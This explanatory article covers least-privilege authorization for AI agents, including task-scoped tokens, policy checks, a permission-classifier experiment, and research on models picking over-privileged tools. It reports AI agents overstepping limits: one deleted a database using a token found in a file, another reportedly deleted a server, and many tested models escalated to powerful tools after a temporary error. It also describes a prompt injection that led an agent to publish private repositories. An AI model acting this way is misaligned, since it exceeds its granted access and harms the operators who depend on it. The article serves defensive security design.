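The third step is the hardest to build, because Ana's request is a sentence and a policy service needs precise fields. An ordinary token may allow its holder to send email without specifying to whom or for which task. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a task in a form a server could enforce. Ana's request was easy to translate because she named the operation and the server. If she had written "the shop is down, please fix it", somebody would have had to decide whether that covers deleting and recreating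 the server, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS.

The policy service should also check what prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues propose labelling everything the model reads by its source and requiring a new authorization for any change the agent makes after reading untrusted text. This rule would be demanding for an operations agent because server logs contain text that outsiders typed, such as the web addresses they requested. It could apply to nearly every restart.

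### Why the starting identity must not be an administrator

An agent needs a credential before it can ask for one, which Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. They solve it by separating the agent's initial identity from its authority to act, which it receives only after the policy check.

If the starting identity had administrator rights, the agent could bypass the rest of the procedure. If its request to delete a server were refused, it could delete the server anyway with the credential it already had. It wouldn't need to be malicious, since PocketOS's agent used a token it had found just to get past an obstacle. The starting credential also has to work whenever the agent runs, so any right attached to it is a standing right, even if the other credentials are short-lived.

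The starting identity should also be unable to change the policy, create accounts or add itself to a group with more rights. An intruder who takes over the agent can still send requests in its name, but gets only the access the policy allows for the current task.

The service that issues the credentials now holds the power to restart any server, so it needs at least as much protection as the signing key that OpenAI's agents stole from Hugging Face.

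### Where to check the call

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the check and find a trade-off. Close to the model, software can see the task and the conversation, but an agent can more easily get around it. Close to the server, the check is hard to avoid but has little context. Three of the six places illustrate this:

| Place | What the check can see | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
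| The agent's own software | The task, the earlier steps and the proposed call | By running another program or using another credential |
| A gateway in front of the tools | The call and the caller, and the task if the agent's software passes it on | By reaching the server without the gateway |
| The platform that runs the server | The operation, the server and the credential | Only with another credential that the platform accepts |

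They recommend using several of these together. The large cloud providers already let customers restrict which kinds of tools an agent may call, but the agent's credential doesn't record which task justifies a particular call.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a procedure in which an agent starts with narrow permissions and requests more when a server refuses an operation. The procedure covers only the connection between the agent's software and the tool server, so a server beyond the tool server may still receive no indication that Ana asked for the restart.

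Some services now offer narrow tokens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. The paper also cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

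A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. GitHub already lets an application obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. But the user's next task may require changing code to fix a failing build, and the one after that may involve another repository, so a person or a program has to choose the right token for each task.

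### A test on 600 office tasks

A small language model could choose which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained one on 500 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments and tested it on another 100. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email to outsiders.

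The design has three layers. The first limits each agent to the permissions of its department. The second is the trained model, a classifier that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third prohibits dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests in the same task, unless company policy allows that department to do both.

Noyan weighted each permission three for high risk, two for medium or one for low. There are four high-risk permissions, eight medium and three low, so an agent with all of them scores 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The test measured how much of this total each arrangement withheld.

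| Arrangement | Risk-weighted permissions withheld | Test tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% | 0 of 100 |
| Department limits only | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction in permissions. The comparison with an agent that holds every permission exaggerates the benefit, since few companies would set one up that way, but the classifier also withheld 78.3% of the permissions that remained after the department limits.

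The 84.4% is the share of total permission weight that the classifier withheld, including permissions it withheld by mistake. It doesn't measure unsafe actions prevented, because Noyan ran no live agent. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. A perfect classifier would score at most about 86%, because the permissions that this classifier correctly granted already make up about 14% of the total weight. The useful result is that the classifier withheld most of the permissions that tasks didn't need, but it also obstructed almost a quarter of the tasks.

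That result did not meet the standard Noyan set before the experiments. The standard required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that the classifier's precision, roughly the share of its grants that were correct, average at least 90% across permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tested for comparison, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks at its usual setting but gave 42% of them a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the trained classifier at the same setting.

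Because the test included only 100 tasks, the true share of obstructed tasks could plausibly be between 16% and 32%. The tasks are also synthetic, and real ones may be vaguer. Even at 23%, a company whose agents perform 400 tasks a day would have 92 that fail or need someone to approve another permission. If one employee handled them all, approval fatigue would soon become a problem again.

### Whether a withheld credential can be misused

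Noyan argues for withholding permissions on the grounds that "a credential absent from an agent's context cannot be misused", however cleverly the agent reasons. This is an advantage over monitoring, which has to recognise every harmful action. But the credential has to be absent from everything the agent can reach. PocketOS's agent deleted the database using a token that the company had not given it but that it found in a file.

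The argument also doesn't cover tasks that need powerful rights. To restart web-07, the agent needs a credential that can interrupt the web shop, and it can misuse that credential by restarting the server during a sale. The agent can do more damage if the platform's permissions are broad. If the only suitable one is "administer servers", the agent can also delete web-07, even though the classifier chose correctly.

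The test shows the same problem. The permission to read databases alone accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants at the recommended setting. It covers both a list of office addresses and the payroll, so a classifier can't grant access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

*Task descriptions written by an attacker* are a more serious difficulty. The classifier relies on the description, and Noyan concedes that it will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". According to the earlier paper that introduced the design, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a deceived classifier can at worst grant everything the department may have, minus the prohibited combinations. The later test shows how much that is:

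| Department | Most it may have, out of 31 | After removing prohibited combinations | Legitimate tasks the prohibitions would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 (84%) | 23 (74%) | 6.0% |
| Security | 26 (84%) | 23 (74%) | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 22 (71%) | 19 (61%) | 31.1% |
| Customer Success | 21 (68%) | 21 (68%) | 0% |
| Finance | 19 (61%) | 19 (61%) | 0% |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 (52%) | 16 (52%) | 0% |

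An attacker who controlled an engineering agent's task description could therefore obtain up to 74% of the total weight, compared with an average of about 16% when the classifier works. Engineering is presumably also the department whose agents restart servers. The prohibitions help a little, but they block many legitimate tasks because they remove a permission before work starts. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have used both permissions in the prohibited combination. Refusing the second permission only when an agent tries to use it would avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan has not tested that version.

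Such an attack is more likely when outsiders can write the descriptions. If Ana types her request into an internal tool, an outsider can't change it without taking over her account. If the agent takes its tasks from a queue of customer complaints, any customer can write a description. In that case, a company could have an employee choose the task type from a fixed list and give the classifier only that choice.

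### Models that choose the more powerful tool

Permissions matter more if an agent can't be relied on to use only the rights it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 language models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios, as cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

Each scenario gives a model one task and six simulated tools. Three have ordinary rights and three have more power than the task needs, but any of the six can complete it. In one scenario, the model has to change an employee's manager in the personnel system. An ordinary tool makes the change with the usual checks and notifications, while a more powerful one writes directly to the database.

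The ordinary tools fail the first time the model calls them, with a temporary error such as a lost connection. The model has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the model uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. The share of over-privileged cases ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

The finding is mostly about how models react to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found the same pattern. When no tool failed, two small Qwen models used powerful tools in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. When tools failed,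 they used powerful tools prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4%.

In the rerun, three of the eight models, all from the Qwen family, exceeded 30%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% in the original to 12.9%, apparently because it often called nonexistent tools after an error, not because it was more cautious. Such differences suggest that the exact percentages depend on how researchers run the models.

The original measure also misses something. Every ordinary tool works on the second attempt, so a model never needs a powerful one, even after all three ordinary tools have failed once. Yang and colleagues don't count a model that escalates at that point. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues do, and some models look much worse:

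| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful in the first column, but it used a powerful tool in most scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it also rarely finished the task. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That may be the best response for a production server, though Ana would still have to restart the server herself.

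Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also tested two cheap remedies. One was an instruction to prefer the tool with the fewest rights and to retry before using a stronger one. The other was a label on each tool showing what kind of access it has and a score for its power from one to ten. Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish an article show the difference:

- With neither, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a powerful one.
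- With labels only, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one.
- With labels and the instruction, it tried the first ordinary tool again, which worked.

Labels alone mostly delayed the escalation. With both remedies, the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest increase among the eight models, but it still used powerful tools in 39.3% of scenarios. Yang and colleagues also reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of powerful tool use from 64.9% to 27.0% by training it specifically to prefer ordinary tools. General safety training didn't reliably have this effect. After it, two other models refused many more harmful requests, but one chose over-privileged tools only slightly less often and the other chose them more often.

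The tools were simulated and the models now have successors, so the rates may not apply to the agents companies use now. The results still suggest testing agents with tools that fail, because most of these models would have looked safe in a test where every tool worked.

Suppose the restart command in the server example returns a temporary error, and the agent also has a tool that deletes and rebuilds servers. Many of the tested models might try the rebuild. If the agent instead has only a credential for restarting web-07, it can retry, report the problem or ask for permission to rebuild. If it asks, the policy service can refuse, but this helps only if the service doesn't approve every request.

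### Fifteen minutes and nine seconds

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. At that speed, an agent could delete 100 databases one after another before a 15-minute token expired, even though 15 minutes is a short lifetime by most standards. With a one-minute token, it could still delete six.

If an agent makes a mistake just after receiving a token, the operation and target that the token permits matter much more than its lifetime. For example, a 15-minute token that only permits restarting web-07 can't be used to delete anything.

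Letting each credential work only once is one way to avoid relying on time limits. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes tying each credential to a signed description of one action. An agent could restart web-07 but couldn't use the same credential to restart it again five minutes later. At PocketOS, a single deletion was enough to cause the damage, so this design would have limited it only if the description had named the right action.

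An approval can also go out of date while a command waits in a queue, for example if web-07 has become the only server running the shop. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes giving the agent's current authority a version number. Each approval carries the number that was valid when the system issued it. If a relevant change narrows what the agent may do, the number goes up, and the software protecting the server rejects approvals with the old number. Shajari has tested this only in a simulated trading system.

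Some harm happens too quickly for these measures to stop. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a disclosure "can happen in seconds", and recommend either forbidding rights whose misuse is irreversible or requiring approval for each use.

### When the policy approves every request

A company that finds refusals inconvenient might let its policy service approve every request. Its agents would then effectively have standing privilege, because an agent could keep administrator access all day by renewing a 15-minute token 96 times.

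An approval policy that refuses some requests can still be inconsistent. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate phones and answer permission requests themselves. When a calendar app asked for access to the user's contacts, the agents were more likely to agree if their task involved the calendar than if it involved music, although the request was identical. The effect was strongest for Doubao and Qwen and weaker for Gemini and GPT. An agent that is trying to finish a task is therefore a poor choice to decide which rights the task justifies.

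Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest a budget as a compromise between automatic approval and constant prompts. Their "elastic least privilege" gives an agent a few permanent rights and charges it for every minute it holds more. The charge depends on two things:

- *How powerful the right is.* Reading has a weight of one, changing things three and administering nine.
- *How close the agent is to a forbidden combination.* One such combination is reading untrusted text, having access to private data and being able to send data out or change things. If the agent has one of the three, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two it is 1 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

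The agent keeps these marks until its session ends. If it reads private data and then gives up its read permission, it still can't publish anything, because the data may remain in its memory.

In their example, an agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at five units a minute. It has read public comments, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding the right to change public code gives the agent a second mark, so both rights together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that reads first, asks for the second right only when it knows what to change, and returns both afterwards uses 93 units, including a surcharge for repeated requests.

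They also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction misleads the agent into requesting one private repository a minute. Each new request raises the amount charged against the agent's budget, and after eight repositories the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The owner receives a single question about 22 more repositories, which looks odd because the agent's task was to summarise some comments. The forbidden combination, rather than the budget, blocks the agent's attempts to publish the code.

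The numbers are invented to illustrate the idea, and nobody has tested it with real agents. An attacker can use up the budget to stop legitimate work, and a budget that is too generous restricts little. The budget limits how long an agent holds extra rights, so without the ban on certain combinations it would do little to prevent a nine-second mistake. Still, it would count heavily against an agent that renewed its rights 96 times a day, which a policy that judges each request separately wouldn't do.

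### New identities or better machine accounts

Supporters of a new kind of identity for agents argue that a machine account identifies a program whose behaviour is fairly stable. Surapani and colleagues say an agent differs from such a program in four ways. It interprets its goals, may exist for only a few minutes, can gain new tools while it runs, and can pass work to other agents. They want its identity record to include the person it acts for, its current tools and the limits of its task. If a company connects an approved calendar agent to the payment system, the agent becomes much more powerful, but its account name and code may stay the same.

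Shajari adds that companies trust employees with broad rights partly because of controls outside the computer system, such as the threat of losing a job or professional reputation. That threat doesn't apply to an agent, which has no career. An agent's model, instructions or memory can also change while it keeps the same account, so Shajari argues that its authority shouldn't automatically continue after such a change.

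On the opposing view, existing tools can handle most of this. An early proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, treats agents as ordinary programs with delegated authority and requires systems to preserve information about the user. A company can give each agent its own machine account and issue a separate token for what the user has delegated. It can also treat a new model or tool like a new software release, with its own account and a new review. This is practical because every server already supports machine accounts, while a new type of identity is useful only once other systems accept it.

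Both sides want a named agent, narrow rights and a record of the person behind each action, so they disagree less than it seems. For one agent inside one company with a fixed set of tools, well-managed machine accounts are probably enough. Surapani and colleagues themselves say that identity, enforcement and logging are the priorities in that setting and that much of the rest can wait.

The case for permissions issued for one task is stronger when several organisations are involved. If Ana's agent asks a supplier's agent to restart a server at a third company, that company may see only a valid token from the supplier. It doesn't know about Ana and may not find out if she cancels the task. Better account management at any one of the three companies wouldn't solve this, because they need a shared way to pass on who authorised what.

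NIST is still working on the question. Its draft concept paper of 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlines a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access. The project would adapt existing identity and access systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, which puts it closer to those who favour better machine accounts. But the paper also identifies gaps in current practice, according to Surapani and colleagues, and calls for logs that agents can't alter.

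The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a 10 November conference talk on NIST's next steps. Singapore's government framework for AI agents also requires companies to be able to trace and audit what agents do, but Surapani and colleagues note that it lacks technical detail.

### How far companies are from this

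Most companies would have to change a lot before they could issue permissions for single tasks. In a 2026 survey by Strata, which sells identity software, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. A company that can't tell which person an agent is working for can't check that person's rights before issuing a credential. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that it may not be representative, and Strata benefits if companies worry about this problem.

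Standing rights also tend to be much broader than their holders need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more rights than necessary. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. The 1% figure also exaggerates how much a company could safely remove, because some unused permissions are needed in emergencies. But a company that gives an agent one of these accounts also gives it the unused permissions.
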